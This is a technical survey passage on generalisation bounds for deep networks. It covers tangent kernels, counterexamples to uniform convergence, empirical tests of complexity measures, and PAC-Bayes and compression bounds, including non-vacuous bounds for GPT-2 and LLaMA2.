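In their paper on infinitely wide networks, Arora and colleagues computed the exact tangent kernels of convolutional networks and compared the kernels with the networks on CIFAR-10. They trained the networks without data augmentation, batch normalisation or other additions that the kernels lacked. The networks had 1,024 channels per layer. "Pooling" means averaging each channel over the whole image before the last layer.

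| Layers | Network | Its kernel | Network with pooling | Its kernel |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 60.0% | 64.5% | 63.8% | 70.5% |
| 4 | 60.2% | 65.5% | 80.9% | 75.9% |
| 6 | 64.1% | 66.0% | 83.8% | 76.7% |
| 11 | 69.5% | 65.9% | 82.9% | 77.4% |
| 21 | 75.6% | 64.1% | 83.3% | 77.1% |

The best network was 6.3 points more accurate than the best kernel. Without pooling, only the networks kept improving with depth. The kernels were more accurate at three layers, though the three-layer network without pooling never fully fitted its training data. Arora and colleagues concluded that theory based on tangent kernels probably can't fully explain the success of neural networks.

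Better kernels narrow the gap. *Enhanced Convolutional Neural Tangent Kernels* (2019) reports 89% accuracy on CIFAR-10 for a kernel with a modified pooling step and mirrored copies of the images. This kernel corresponds to a wide network in which only the last layer is trained. The small Inception network in the random-label study reached the same accuracy with its regularisers on.

On some problems, a learner that can choose its features needs far fewer examples than any fixed kernel. By the representer theorem, a kernel machine's prediction is a weighted sum of the n functions K(xᵢ,·), which depend on the training inputs but not on the labels. Take N possible targets that are uncorrelated with one another and have an average square of 1. A space of n dimensions can contain, on average, at most a share n/N of each target, so the squared error averaged over the targets is at least

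1 − n/N.

Suppose the buyer records 100 independent measurements per mango, each +1 or −1 with equal probability, and the label is the product of three of them. There are 161,700 possible triples, and their products are uncorrelated. A kernel machine with any kernel needs at least 129,360 mangoes to bring the average squared error down to 0.2.

A small network can compute the product of three measurements if its hidden units ignore the other 97. If training finds a triple that fits every label, the union bound limits its risk to (ln 161,700 + ln 20)/n at δ = 0.05. With 300 mangoes, this limit is 5%, or a squared error of 0.2 for labels of +1 and −1. The argument concerns only the number of examples needed, and it doesn't show that gradient descent would find the right triple.

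Prior knowledge can close this gap without feature learning. If the buyer knows that the three measurements are adjacent in a row of 100, only 98 targets are possible, and the lower bound is zero once n reaches 98. Favero (2025), in *The Physics of Data and Tasks*, analysed a related case in which the target depends on small patches of the input and the networks are convolutional and infinitely wide. These networks avoid the usual rapid growth in the number of examples needed as the input dimension increases, because their kernels adapt to the spatial scale of the target.

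### When the kernel changes during training

When a network learns features, its tangent kernel changes, and the final kernel depends on the training labels. But the kernel bounds assume that the analyst chose the kernel before seeing those labels.

The bound can be badly wrong if it uses the final tangent kernel. Suppose the last step of a network multiplies g(x), the output of the earlier steps, by a weight a. The gradient with respect to a is g(x), so the tangent kernel contains the term g(x)g(x′). If training has made g match 10,000 coin-toss labels, this term is the kernel built from the memorised list. For that kernel, the margin bound gave a risk of 3.2% when the true risk was 50%.

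One way to make the bound valid is to split the data. The analyst trains the network on one half, freezes its tangent kernel and fits a kernel machine on the other half. The kernel then does not depend on the second half, so the bound applies. But it covers the new kernel machine, not the original network, and only half of the examples count towards n.

The 2026 bounds of Li and Xu use the trained network's features without splitting the data or assuming that the weights stay near their starting values. To compare two networks, Li and Xu change the weights one layer at a time and add up the resulting changes in output. This sum is exact, whereas the tangent kernel relies on a linear approximation around the initial weights. Their prior has to cover every subspace that the learned features might occupy, and they prove that this adds about as much to the bound as describing the weights within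 a single known subspace. In their experiments, the features occupied fewer effective directions as training went on, which lowers the bound.

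## Tests of whether the bounds explain generalisation, 2019–2026

Most bounds for deep networks are too large to give a useful guarantee, but they could still explain generalisation if they rose and fell with the actual error. Since 2019, several groups have tested this by training networks under many settings and comparing the bounds with the errors. Others have proved limits on what such bounds can achieve.

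### Bounds that grow with the training set

More training data usually lowers the test error, so a bound that explains generalisation should fall as well. In *Uniform convergence may be unable to explain generalization in deep learning*, Nagarajan and Kolter (2019) tested whether this happens for the spectral bound of Bartlett and colleagues and the PAC-Bayes version by Neyshabur and colleagues. They trained five-layer fully connected networks of width 1,024 on different numbers of MNIST digits, updating the weights after every image. They stopped training once 99% of the training images had a margin of at least 10, so that the margins were comparable across training-set sizes.

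The test error fell in proportion to n^(−0.43), where n is the number of training examples, while both bounds grew at least as fast as n^0.68. Ten times as much data therefore divides the test error by about 2.7 and multiplies the bounds by at least 4.8. The product of the spectral norms grew roughly in proportion to n, and the distance of the weights from their starting values grew at least as fast as n^0.4. Together they more than cancelled the √n in the bounds' denominator. Bounds based on VC dimension shrink with more data, because the VC dimension depends only on the architecture.

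Belkin and colleagues had already seen norms grow with the number of training examples, n, in kernel machines, but label noise caused that growth, and Nagarajan and Kolter added no noise. Nagarajan and Kolter also considered measuring distance from the centre of the region that training reaches, instead of from the starting weights. This wouldn't help much, because two networks trained from the same starting weights on different samples also ended up further apart as n grew. The growth depends on the training settings, and the bounds were better with larger batches.

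### A classifier that defeats uniform convergence

Nagarajan and Kolter then asked whether any choice of class could rescue uniform convergence, and constructed a linear classifier for which none can. Each input has a signal part and a noise part. The signal part is 2yu, where y is the label, +1 or −1, and u is a fixed vector of length 1/√n. The noise part z has D coordinates, which are independent normal variables with mean 0 and variance 32/D, so its squared length is close to 32. Training starts with all weights at zero and adds y times the input for every example. The learned weights are

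2nu on the signal part and Σ yᵢzᵢ on the noise part.

Suppose n is 10,000 and D is 1,024n, about ten million. On a new example, the signal part contributes 2n × 2 × (1/n) = 4 to the margin. The new noise is unrelated to the training noise, so it contributes a random amount with mean 0 and standard deviation 32√(n/D) = 1. The classifier is wrong only when this amount is below −4, so its risk is about 0.003%.

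The noise weights include each training example's own noise, which adds about 32 to that example's margin. Training margins are therefore about 36, and the training error is zero.

Reversing the sign of the noise part in every training example, while leaving the signals and labels unchanged, changes the noise's contribution from +32 to −32. The margins fall to about −28, and the classifier gets all 10,000 examples wrong. Since the noise is symmetric around zero, the reversed sample S′ was exactly as likely to be drawn as the original sample S.

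A uniform convergence bound may fail on a collection of training sets with total probability δ. Nagarajan and Kolter let the analyst discard any such collection and keep only the classifiers that training produces from the remaining sets, which makes the class as small as possible. With δ = 0.05, a random training set S and its reversal S′ both remain with probability at least 90%. In almost all of these cases, the classifier learned from S has a risk near 0 but an empirical risk of 1 on S′. Since the class contains this classifier and the bound must also hold on S′, even the tightest two-sided bound is close to 1.

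Considering only the models that gradient descent finds doesn't help, because nearly all of them are already good. For any single classifier, the samples on which it does badly are extremely rare, and Hoeffding's inequality easily bounds their probability. But each classifier has its own bad samples, and the analyst can discard only one small set of samples for the whole class.

The ordinary margin bound also fails here. The weight vector has length 6√n, the inputs have length about 5.7 and the margins are about 36, so the complexity term 2BR/(γ√n) is about 189 percentage points. If D grows in proportion to n, adding data does not change this figure.

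Nagarajan and Kolter found the same effect in a network with 100,000 hidden ReLUs, trained to separate points on two spheres in 1,000 dimensions, with radii of 1 and 1.1. As the number of training points n grew from about 4,000 to 65,000, the test error fell roughly as 1/√n. They then moved every training point to the other sphere and switched its label. The new sample was as likely as the original, but the network misclassified all of it. They conjecture that deep networks in general learn boundaries that are simple overall but have tiny irregularities near the training points.

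### Replies to the counterexample

In the linear example, the empirical risk on S′ is far above the true risk. A guarantee only needs to rule out a true risk far above the empirical risk, so a one-sided bound could in principle succeed. Nagarajan and Kolter acknowledge that their theorem doesn't cover such a bound. But the standard proofs limit the error in both directions by the same amount. Rademacher complexity does so because its random signs are symmetric, and they show that PAC-Bayes bounds are also nearly vacuous in these examples.

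The theorem also doesn't cover training with explicit regularisation, such as weight decay. Uniform convergence may still explain generalisation in that case, but the puzzle raised by the random-label experiments was why networks generalise fairly well without explicit regularisation.

Negrea, Dziugaite and Roy (2019), in *In Defense of Uniform Convergence*, reply that uniform convergence can still do part of the work if the analyst applies it to a different model. Let h be the trained model and g a surrogate, a similar model that is easier to analyse. Then

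R(h) − R̂(h) = [R(h) − R(g)] + [R(g) − R̂(g)] + [R̂(g) − R̂(h)].

Only the middle term needs uniform convergence, and only over the possible surrogates. In the linear example, g could be the classifier with its noise weights set to zero. This g is the same for every sample, so the fixed-model bound applies. Neither g nor the original classifier makes training errors, so the last term is zero. The first term is the 0.003% risk that the noise weights add.

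But calculating that 0.003% required the noise distribution, which an analyst with only a training sample doesn't know. Nagarajan and Kolter had considered the same simplified classifier and objected that a bound for it doesn't fully explain why the original classifier works. Negrea and colleagues' decomposition separates the part of the gap that uniform convergence explains from the part that needs other arguments.

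Negrea and colleagues mainly apply their method to the shortest exact fit in linear regression with noisy labels. Under the conditions for benign overfitting, the true gap between test and training error approaches the noise variance, σ². Yet a two-sided uniform bound can't converge to 1.5σ² or less for any class that contains the fit with probability above 2/3. As a surrogate, they use the shortest exact fit to the same inputs with the noise removed from the labels. Uniform convergence does hold for these surrogates. The gap of about σ² comes from the difference in training error between the surrogate and the original fit, because the surrogate doesn't fit the noise. Removing the noise requires knowing the true weights, so nobody could compute the surrogate in practice. The result therefore explains why the fit generalises but can't be used to certify that a particular fit will.

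Other researchers accepted the case against uniform convergence and tried different approaches. Chatterjee and Zielinski (2022), in *On the Generalization Mystery in Deep Learning*, argue that generalisation comes from a stability that depends on the data, unlike the uniform stability that the random-label experiment counted against. Gradient descent averages the gradients of all the examples. If four examples share a useful feature, the average gradient for that feature can be four times as large as for a feature that only one example has. Replacing one example then hardly changes what the network learns. With random labels the examples share little, so the network has to fit them one by one. Nagarajan (2021), in *Explaining generalization in deep learning*, instead estimates generalisation from unlabelled data, without any measure of complexity.

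### Ranking thousands of networks

A counterexample shows that a bound can fail, but not how often it fails on ordinary networks. In *Fantastic Generalization Measures and Where to Find Them*, Jiang, Neyshabur and colleagues (2019) trained more than 10,000 convolutional networks and computed over 40 complexity measures for them. A complexity measure is any number that should be lower when the generalisation gap is smaller. Some of the measures came from bounds and others from experiments.

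For their main set, Jiang and colleagues trained 2,187 networks on CIFAR-10, one for every combination of three values for each of seven settings: batch size, dropout, learning rate, depth, width, weight decay and optimiser. They repeated this grid five times and also trained networks on photographs of house numbers (SVHN). They aimed to stop every network at the same training loss, because otherwise the loss alone could have predicted the generalisation gap.

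Jiang and colleagues scored each measure by checking, for every pair of networks, whether the one with the higher value also had the larger generalisation gap. Kendall's τ is the share of pairs in the right order minus the share in the wrong order, so it runs from −1 to 1, and guessing gives 0. A high τ can be misleading. A measure that reflected only a network's depth and was otherwise random would have a τ of 0.36. Jiang and colleagues therefore also computed τ among networks that differed in only one setting, and averaged it over all seven settings. This average, called Ψ, is only 0.11 for the depth-only measure.

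The table gives both scores for some of the measures on CIFAR-10. The path norm multiplies the squared weights along each path from input to output, then sums these products over all paths. Sharpness depends on how far the weights can move before the training error reaches 10%, with random moves for the PAC-Bayes measure and the most damaging moves for worst-case sharpness.

| Measure | τ | Ψ |
|---|---|---|
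| Spectral bound | −0.54 | −0.43 |
| Distance from starting weights | −0.26 | −0.34 |
| VC dimension | −0.25 | −0.15 |
| Size of the weights | 0.07 | 0.05 |
| Inverse of the margin | 0.12 | 0.12 |
| Path norm | 0.37 | 0.31 |
| PAC-Bayes sharpness | 0.29 | 0.36 |
| Worst-case sharpness | 0.40 | 0.40 |
| Worst-case sharpness, moves scaled to each weight | 0.48 | 0.52 |

The spectral bound ordered only about 23% of pairs of networks correctly, so the reverse ranking would have been much more accurate. It did worst when depth varied, scoring −0.91, because deeper networks tended to have smaller generalisation gaps while the bound rises with depth. More dropout also tended to narrow the gap while the norms increased. The margin alone predicted the gap only weakly, and it ranked the effect of dropout in the wrong direction.

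A sharpness measure ranked the networks' generalisation gaps best, with a Ψ slightly above the 0.49 scored by the true gap plus a random error (standard deviation 2 percentage points). But this measure is only the inverse of the size of the weight perturbations, which is one ingredient of a bound, so ranking the gaps well doesn't make it a guarantee on their size.

A measure can also track the gap without influencing it, if the same setting changes both. Jiang and colleagues therefore fixed up to two settings at a time and calculated how much information the order of the measure's values still gave about the order of the gaps, on a scale from 0 to 1. The lowest score over all choices of settings was 0.054 for the best sharpness measure, 0.036 for the spectral bound and 0.024 for the path norm. The spectral bound scores well because the test gives a consistently wrong order the same score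 as a consistently right one.

### Failures hidden by averages

A measure with a good average score may still get the effect of a particular change wrong every time. Dziugaite, Drouin and colleagues (*In Search of Robust Measures of Generalization*, 2020) therefore scored each measure by its worst case, arguing that a theory of generalisation should be judged by its weakest prediction.

Each of their test cases was a pair of configurations that differed in one respect, such as three layers against four. They trained each configuration with ten random seeds and compared every network from one with every network from the other, which gave 100 pairs. The error of a measure was the weighted share of pairs in which it wrongly predicted whether generalisation error would rise or fall. They tested 24 measures, with 1.6 million comparisons in all, and varied the learning rate, width, depth, dataset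 and training-set size. They left out cases where the difference in generalisation error was too small to distinguish from random variation. This left 328 of the 4,000 cases in which only the width changed.

Each measure had at least one case in which it predicted the wrong direction every time. A coin flip would be wrong half the time in each case, so no measure beat a coin flip on worst-case error.

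This is a severe test, since even a measure that was right in 99% of cases would fail it. The results for each setting are more informative. Most measures correctly predicted the effect of more training data, although some norm-based ones rose as the training set grew, mostly in shallow and narrow networks. Norm-based measures did better than the rest when only the learning rate changed. When depth changed, many measures failed in most cases, but a few based on PAC-Bayes held up in some, such as going from three layers to four. On average scores, Dziugaite and colleagues broadly agreed with the earlier study that the path norm and PAC-Bayes sharpness did well and spectral measures did poorly.

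They also explain why a valid bound can fail such tests. The norm of a support vector machine's weights appears in its risk bound, but multiplying the weights by 10 doesn't change any prediction. The norm indicates the risk only because this training method, on this data, produces a small norm when the margin is wide. If something else changes the norm, it no longer indicates the risk.

### Later tests of margins and path norms

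The margins in these studies were differences between output scores. Another kind of margin is the distance an image, or its representation inside the network, has to move before the predicted label changes. Mouton (2024), in *On margin-based generalization prediction in deep neural networks*, tested such distances on PGDL, a public benchmark for predicting generalisation, and found that in many cases a large margin did not correspond to a low test error.

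One likely problem is that the shortest path to the decision boundary may pass through images unlike any in the data. Mouton therefore proposed constrained margins, which measure the distance only along directions in which the training data vary substantially. These generally predicted generalisation better than all the other margin measures, and they also outperformed other recent complexity measures on the benchmark. The thesis covers small images and networks of modest depth, and presents constrained margins as an empirical predictor, not as part of a bound.

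The path norm, one of the better measures in both large studies, did badly in a more recent test. Zhang and Louis (2025), in *Position*, trained ResNet-50 on FashionMNIST, a dataset of small clothing images, and changed only the optimiser or its learning rate between set-ups. With stochastic gradient descent and momentum, the path norm started near 100,000 and fell as the training set grew. Switching to the Adam optimiser at the same learning rate reduced it to about 0.1, and it no longer rose or fell steadily with more data. With a tenth of that learning rate, it rose back above 100,000 and then fell by four orders of magnitude as data were added. The test error hardly differed between the three set-ups. Dividing the path norm by the margin didn't remove the problem.

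The learning rate also determined whether the path norm rose or fell as the share of wrong labels increased. For networks whose outputs don't depend on the overall scale of their weights, Zhang and Louis proved that two training schedules can give exactly the same predictor at every step while the weights differ greatly in size. Any measure that depends on the size of the weights can then differ by orders of magnitude between networks that make identical predictions.

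The PAC-Bayes sharpness measure was much less sensitive to such changes, but it had almost the same values on MNIST, FashionMNIST and CIFAR-10, although their test errors were far apart. A different PAC-Bayes bound, based on the probability that random weights fit the training set, ranked the three datasets correctly. This bound doesn't depend on how the network was trained, so it can't show the effect of the optimiser or of learned features.

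### Why no such bound is tight everywhere

Gastpar and colleagues call a generalisation bound uniformly tight if, with high probability, it is close to the true risk for every combination of training algorithm and data distribution. They proved that a bound that depends only on the training set, the learned model and the class it comes from cannot be uniformly tight if the class has VC dimension d and the sample has at most d/2 examples. Under these conditions, every such bound misses the true risk by about 12.5 percentage points or more in many combinations.

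The proof compares two algorithms for which the bound has the same inputs. Suppose a class shatters 20,000 mangoes, a coin toss decides whether each one is good, and the buyer draws a sample of 10,000. One algorithm happens to favour the true labelling, which always fits the sample, so it outputs that labelling and has zero risk. The other picks at random among all the labellings that fit. The sample omits at least half of the mangoes, and this algorithm mislabels about half of those, so its risk is about 25% or more.

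In both cases, the sample has coin-toss labels, and the model matches them on the sample and assigns coin-toss labels everywhere else. The pair of sample and model therefore has the same distribution in both cases, so no formula based on the pair can distinguish the two algorithms. An estimate of 12.5% would be wrong by at least about 12.5 points for either algorithm. A valid upper bound must also hold for the second algorithm, so it is at least about 25 points too high for the first.

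A margin bound can be loose even when the true rule is simple. If the inputs are spread evenly over a sphere and the algorithm favours the correct flat boundary, both the risk and the training error are zero. But some inputs still lie very close to the boundary, so the margin is tiny and the bound is large.

Bounds that also take the training algorithm into account can distinguish the two mango algorithms, but Gastpar and colleagues proved a trade-off for these bounds too. Suppose the label is the product of some of an input's measurements, each +1 or −1. Two different products agree on exactly half of all inputs, so a learned product has a risk of either 0 or 50%. An algorithm can learn a favoured family of products from few examples by choosing a member of that family whenever one fits the examples. But a product outside the family may have generated the same sample, and then the algorithm's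 choice is no better than guessing. For a natural group of such algorithms, with fewer examples than measurements, any estimate of the risk has, on some distribution, at least a 14% chance of being off by at least 25 percentage points.

A theorem could avoid these results by specifying the distributions for which its bound is tight, which would exclude cases like the coin-toss labels. It could also avoid them by assuming that the algorithm has some property that prevents it from learning the families of functions in the trade-off. Held-out data avoid the problem too, because they provide information that isn't in the training set.

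Gastpar and colleagues think the theorem applies to VC, Rademacher, spectral and path-norm bounds, and to PAC-Bayes bounds with a fixed prior, but they acknowledge that others may disagree or may not regard uniform tightness as important. Someone certifying one network needs a low bound only for that network, and the theorem doesn't rule this out. For example, Dziugaite and Roy computed a nonvacuous PAC-Bayes bound for MNIST. Gastpar and colleagues think its success depends on unstated assumptions, such as that training on this data finds a flat minimum not too far from the starting weights.

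## Bounds from priors and compression, 1999–2026

A bound for a very flexible class can't be tight on every task, but an analyst can choose which tasks it will be tight on. The finite-class bound gives every model the same share of the allowed failure probability δ. An analyst who expects some models to suit the task can give them larger shares, which lowers the bound for those models and raises it for the rest. Most of the non-vacuous bounds computed for deep networks from training data use this idea.

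### A charge for every bit

Before seeing the sample, the analyst gives each model h a weight P(h), such that all the weights add up to at most 1. These weights are the prior. Model h then gets a failure probability of P(h)δ instead of δ/|H|. The rest of the derivation is the same as for a finite class, so with probability at least 1 − δ, for every h at once,

R(h) ≤ R̂(h) + √( (ln(1/P(h)) + ln(1/δ)) / (2n) ).

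This is the countable-hypothesis bound, which allows an infinite class as long as its members can be listed one after another. If all the weights are equal, ln(1/P(h)) equals ln|H| and the bound reduces to the finite-class bound. If the loss has range Δ instead of 1, the square root is multiplied by Δ.

We can build a prior from the lengths of the files that describe models. Suppose each model has its own string of bits, and no model's string is the beginning of another's. A sequence of fair coin tosses, written as bits, starts with a particular string of ℓ bits with probability 2^(−ℓ). The sequence can start with at most one model's string, so these probabilities add up to at most 1 and can serve as the prior. Then ln(1/P(h)) is ℓ ln 2, so each bit in the description adds about 0.69 to the numerator. An ordinary compressed file of C bits doesn't mark its own end, so *Deep Learning is Not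 So Mysterious or Different* adds 2 ln C to cover this.

With a million training examples and δ = 0.05, a model that compresses to 10,000 bits has an allowance of

√( (6,931 + 18 + 3) / 2,000,000 ) = 0.059,

or 5.9 percentage points. For a model of 10 million bits, which is 1.25 megabytes, the allowance is 186 points. In general it is about 59 points times the square root of the number of bits per training example. It reaches 100 points at 2.9 bits per example, and getting it down to 10 points requires about 29,000 bits for a million examples.

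The bound doesn't depend on the number of weights, so a network with a billion weights also has an allowance of 5.9 points if 10,000 bits are enough to reproduce it. The architecture and the program that loads the network don't count towards the total, provided the analyst fixed them beforehand. The length of the shortest possible description is the model's Kolmogorov complexity. Nobody can compute it in general, but the length of any file that reproduces the model is an upper limit on it, and the bound is valid when computed from that length.

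The guarantee covers the model that the compressed file reproduces, so it doesn't extend to the original network if compression changes the predictions. Most networks in a large enough class can't be compressed to 10,000 bits or less, because fewer than 2^10,001 strings are that short.

### PAC-Bayes bounds

Storing a weight to many digits costs many bits, even if the network would work almost as well with a slightly different value. PAC-Bayes bounds, which David McAllester introduced in the late 1990s, avoid paying for digits that don't matter. The analyst replaces the single trained model with a distribution Q over models, which may depend on the data. Bazinet, Zantedeschi and Germain (2026), in *Bound to Disagree*, give the theorem in a form that Andreas Maurer tightened in 2004. For a loss between 0 and 1, with probability at least 1 − δ, for every Q at once,

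E_Q R(h) ≤ E_Q R̂(h) + √( (KL(Q‖P) + ln(2√n/δ)) / (2n) ).

Here E_Q is the average over models drawn from Q, and KL(Q‖P) is E_Q ln(Q(h)/P(h)), the Kullback–Leibler divergence of Q from the prior P. If Q puts all its probability on one model h, the divergence is ln(1/P(h)), and the bound nearly reduces to the countable-hypothesis bound.

The proof measures the gap between two error rates a and b by

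kl(a,b) = a ln(a/b) + (1 − a) ln((1 − a)/(1 − b)).

For a fixed model and n of at least 8, the average of exp(n · kl(R̂(h), R(h))) over samples is at most 2√n. The same limit holds after averaging over P, because P doesn't depend on the sample. By Markov's inequality, the average over P exceeds 2√n/δ with probability at most δ. To pass from P to Q, the proof uses the fact that, for any function g,

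E_Q g(h) ≤ KL(Q‖P) + ln E_P exp(g(h)).

With g(h) = n · kl(R̂(h), R(h)), this limits the kl between the two averaged error rates to at most (KL(Q‖P) + ln(2√n/δ))/n. The theorem follows because kl(a, b) is at least 2(a − b)². Skipping this last step gives a tighter bound, especially when the training error is small.

Suppose the prior for a single weight is a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, and training arrives at the value 1. If Q is normal around that value with standard deviation s, the divergence is ln(1/s) + s²/2. This is 4.6 for s = 0.01 and 2.3 for s = 0.1, so a weight that tolerates ten times as much noise has half the divergence. PAC-Bayes bounds are therefore lower at flat minima, where the weights can move without raising the loss much. Even at 2.3 per weight, a network with a million weights would need more than a million training examples for a bound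 below 100%.

### The first non-vacuous bounds for networks

Dziugaite and Roy (2017) bounded the error of fully connected networks that separated the digits 0–4 from 5–9 in MNIST. After ordinary training, they adjusted the centre of Q and the amount of noise in each weight to minimise the PAC-Bayes bound, with a prior centred on the random starting weights. For a network with 600 hidden units and about 470,000 weights, the bound on the classification error was 16.1%. This bound applies to a randomised network that draws fresh weights from Q for every prediction, not to the original network. The randomised network had a test error of 3.4%, compared with 1.8% for the original. The bound became vacuous when the training labels were random.

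In 2022 Sanae Lotfi, Andrew Gordon Wilson and others bounded the CIFAR-10 error of a network with millions of weights at 16.6%, with 95% confidence. Their method restricts training so that the resulting network compresses well. The weights are θ₀ + Aw, where θ₀ holds random starting values, A is a fixed random matrix and w is a short vector. Training changes only w. A program can regenerate θ₀ and A from a random seed, so a description of the network needs only the seed and w, which is rounded to a few levels and compressed. The bound does not cover networks trained in the usual way.

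The 16.6% bound used a prior trained on some of the CIFAR-10 training images. This is valid if the empirical risk and sample size in the bound come from the remaining images. With a prior chosen without using any of the images, the bound was about 58%. The more of the learning is done in training the prior, the closer the result comes to a bound computed on held-out data.

### Language models, with documents as examples

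A language model gives a probability to each token (a word or part of a word) that could come next. Its loss is the negative base-2 logarithm of the probability it gave to the token that came next, averaged over the text. A model that gives equal probability to each of GPT-2's 50,257 tokens has a loss of 15.62 bits per token. The assumptions above fail here because neighbouring tokens depend on each other and the loss has no upper limit, since a model may give the correct token a probability close to zero.

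Lotfi, Finzi and colleagues (2024), in *Non-Vacuous Generalization Bounds for Large Language Models*, dealt with the first problem by treating each whole document as one independent example. To limit the loss, they mixed the model's probability p with a little random guessing,

(1 − α)p + α/V,

where V is the number of tokens in the vocabulary. If α is 0.1, no token's probability falls below 0.000002, so the loss never exceeds 18.9 bits. A larger α lowers this limit but makes the predictions worse, and the analyst can try several values because the description of the model includes α.

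They trained the smallest GPT-2 architecture, with 124 million weights, from scratch on OpenWebText, a collection of web pages. As in the image work, training changed only a short vector, which determined the entries of pairs of thin matrices. The products of these pairs were added to some of the random starting matrices. The bound for the resulting model was 12.12 bits per token. The bound on how often its top prediction for the next token is wrong was 96.4%, compared with an error rate of 99.99% for random guessing.

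The same architecture trained in the ordinary way had a vacuous bound of 70.76 bits, but its validation loss was 4.35 bits, compared with 10.53 for the certified model. The certified model often produced ungrammatical text, so the guarantee applied to a model of little practical use.

The bound reflects structure in language. When Lotfi and colleagues shuffled the tokens within each training sequence, the bounds became worse, and the bound on first-choice error became vacuous. They also report that bounds improve with model size, but the effect is slight. At 849 million weights, the bound was 12.01 bits, and the bound on first-choice error was 96.5%, marginally higher than for the small model. They searched for the best settings much less thoroughly at the larger sizes, so better bounds may exist for those models.

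### Language models, with tokens as examples

Counting documents wastes most of the data, since one document may contain thousands of tokens. *Unlocking Tokens as Data Points for Generalization Bounds on Larger Language Models* (Lotfi, Kuang and colleagues, 2024) counts tokens instead. For a fixed model, the difference between the loss on a token and its expected value given the preceding text averages to zero, whatever that text is. Azuma's inequality extends Hoeffding's to sequences with this property, so the countable-hypothesis bound holds with n equal to the number of tokens, which is 9 billion for OpenWebText and 1.2 trillion for the Amber dataset.

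The bound also applies to a different quantity, the average loss over the contexts in the given text if the next token after each were drawn again. A context is the text before a token. The theorem doesn't cover new contexts. Lotfi and colleagues reply that most contexts have many possible continuations, so a model can't do well on fresh tokens by recalling the old ones. They also estimated this quantity for GPT-2 models of different sizes and found a 97.9% correlation with accuracy on other language tasks. This is weak evidence of a link between the two, because almost any measure that improves with model size would correlate with accuracy in such a comparison.

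The restriction matters less in antibody design, where biologists propose changes to known sequences. For a model with 94 million weights trained on antibody sequences, the bound was 1.62 bits per token, compared with 4.86 for guessing.

With billions of examples, the bound can stay low even for much larger files, and heavy compression makes it worse. On OpenWebText, the model trained through a short vector had a token-level bound of 10.49 bits, while a GPT-2 of the same size, trained normally and then rounded, had a bound of 7.61 bits. The table gives the results for rounded versions of GPT-2 and of LLaMA2, a family of language models that Meta released in 2023, with the LLaMA2 weights rounded to 2 bits each. Random guessing has a loss of 15.62 bits for GPT-2 and 14.97 bits for LLaMA2.

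| Model before rounding | Text | Bound, bits per token | Bound on errors in the first choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2, 124 million weights | OpenWebText | 7.61 | 74.8% |
| GPT-2, 355 million | OpenWebText | 8.50 | 79.2% |
| GPT-2, 774 million | OpenWebText | 10.47 | 89.5% |
| LLaMA2, 7 billion | Amber | 4.28 | 47.5% |
| LLaMA2, 13 billion | Amber | 4.51 | 47.9% |
| LLaMA2, 70 billion | Amber | 6.39 | 58.3% |

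These certificates cover the rounded models, which still write good text. In both families the bound gets worse with size. Seven billion weights at 2 bits each take up 14 billion bits. Dividing that by twice the 1.2 trillion tokens and multiplying by ln 2 gives 0.0040, whose square root is 0.064. If the range of the loss is 19 bits, the bound adds about 1.2 bits per token to the training loss. For 70 billion weights it adds about 3.8 bits, and the larger model's lower training loss doesn't make up the difference.

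Meta has not said what text it trained LLaMA2 on. The bound is valid whether or not the training data included Amber, because the file-size term accounts for any dependence of the model on Amber. If Amber played no part in training, a held-out bound without this term would be much tighter.

Lotfi and colleagues also computed this kind of bound for tables of token frequencies. A table that predicts each token from the one before it had a bound of 10.5 bits. A table that uses the four preceding tokens was so large that its bound rose to 22.4 bits, while a version of GPT-2 limited to the same four tokens had a bound of 7.9 bits. The network's bound therefore reflects patterns that are too long for a frequency table to store compactly.

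Marc Finzi and others, including Wilson, returned to the effect of model size in *Larger Language Models Provably Generalize Better* (2025). They considered models whose training text grows in proportion to the number of weights, as the Chinchilla scaling laws recommend. At about 20 tokens per weight and 4 bits per weight, a model of any size has 0.2 bits of description per token, so the complexity term under the square root is constant. Finzi and colleagues replaced Azuma's inequality with one that depends on the variance of the loss. Both this variance and the loss added by rounding the weights fall as models grow, so the bound on the gap becomes smaller. The LLaMA2 comparison instead held the text fixed, so the 70-billion-weight model had only a tenth as many tokens per weight as the smallest one. The 2025 result also concerns next-token loss on the contexts in the training text, and its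 small complexity term again depends on rounding the weights.

### Certifying the original network

Bazinet and colleagues found a way to certify a network without compressing it or changing its training. Let f be the network and h a simpler surrogate that already has a good bound. Whenever f gives the wrong label, either h is wrong too or the two models disagree. Therefore

R(f) ≤ R(h) + P( f(x) ≠ h(x) ).

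Measuring disagreement between two models requires no labels. If the analyst has unlabelled examples that played no part in training either model, Hoeffding's fixed-model bound applies to the share on which the models differ.

Suppose the surrogate's risk is at most 6%, and the two models disagree on 2% of 10,000 fresh examples. At δ = 0.05, the true disagreement rate is at most 3.2%, so the network's risk is at most 9.2%. Each bound may fail with probability 0.05, which leaves 90% confidence in the total. If the analyst uses the unlabelled examples to choose the surrogate, the disagreement bound must include a penalty for that choice, which a prior over surrogates can supply.

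The surrogate can be a compressed network, a PAC-Bayes model, or a model determined by a few training examples, as in the perceptron bound. Bazinet and colleagues applied the method to a convolutional network on MNIST, a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10, and two language models, DistilBERT and GPT-2, that classified Amazon reviews as positive or negative. They report non-vacuous bounds for the unmodified networks. Their theorems cover classification error and other losses, although some losses require labelled data to measure the disagreement.

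Negrea and colleagues had also used surrogates, but theirs depended on the unknown true weights. The newer surrogates can be computed, but they require extra data. If the 10,000 fresh examples had labels, the analyst could bound the network's risk directly, with an allowance of 1.2 points and no surrogate. The method is therefore most useful when unlabelled examples are plentiful and labels are expensive. It also does little to explain why f generalises, since it works for any f that agrees with h.

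### Whether compressibility explains generalisation

Wilson, who co-wrote the language-model papers, uses PAC-Bayes and countable-hypothesis bounds to support his claim that generalisation theory needed no rethinking. In his view, these bounds account for both overparameterisation and benign overfitting. The penalty in these bounds depends on the model that training finds, so it doesn't matter how many bad models the network could also express. He recommends a flexible model class with what he calls a soft inductive bias, a preference for some models that doesn't exclude the others.

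His simplest example is a polynomial of degree 150, with a penalty of 2^j times the square of the coefficient of x^j. Because the penalty doubles with each degree, the fit uses high powers only when the data require them. The polynomial fits simple curves without overfitting and can fit pure noise exactly.

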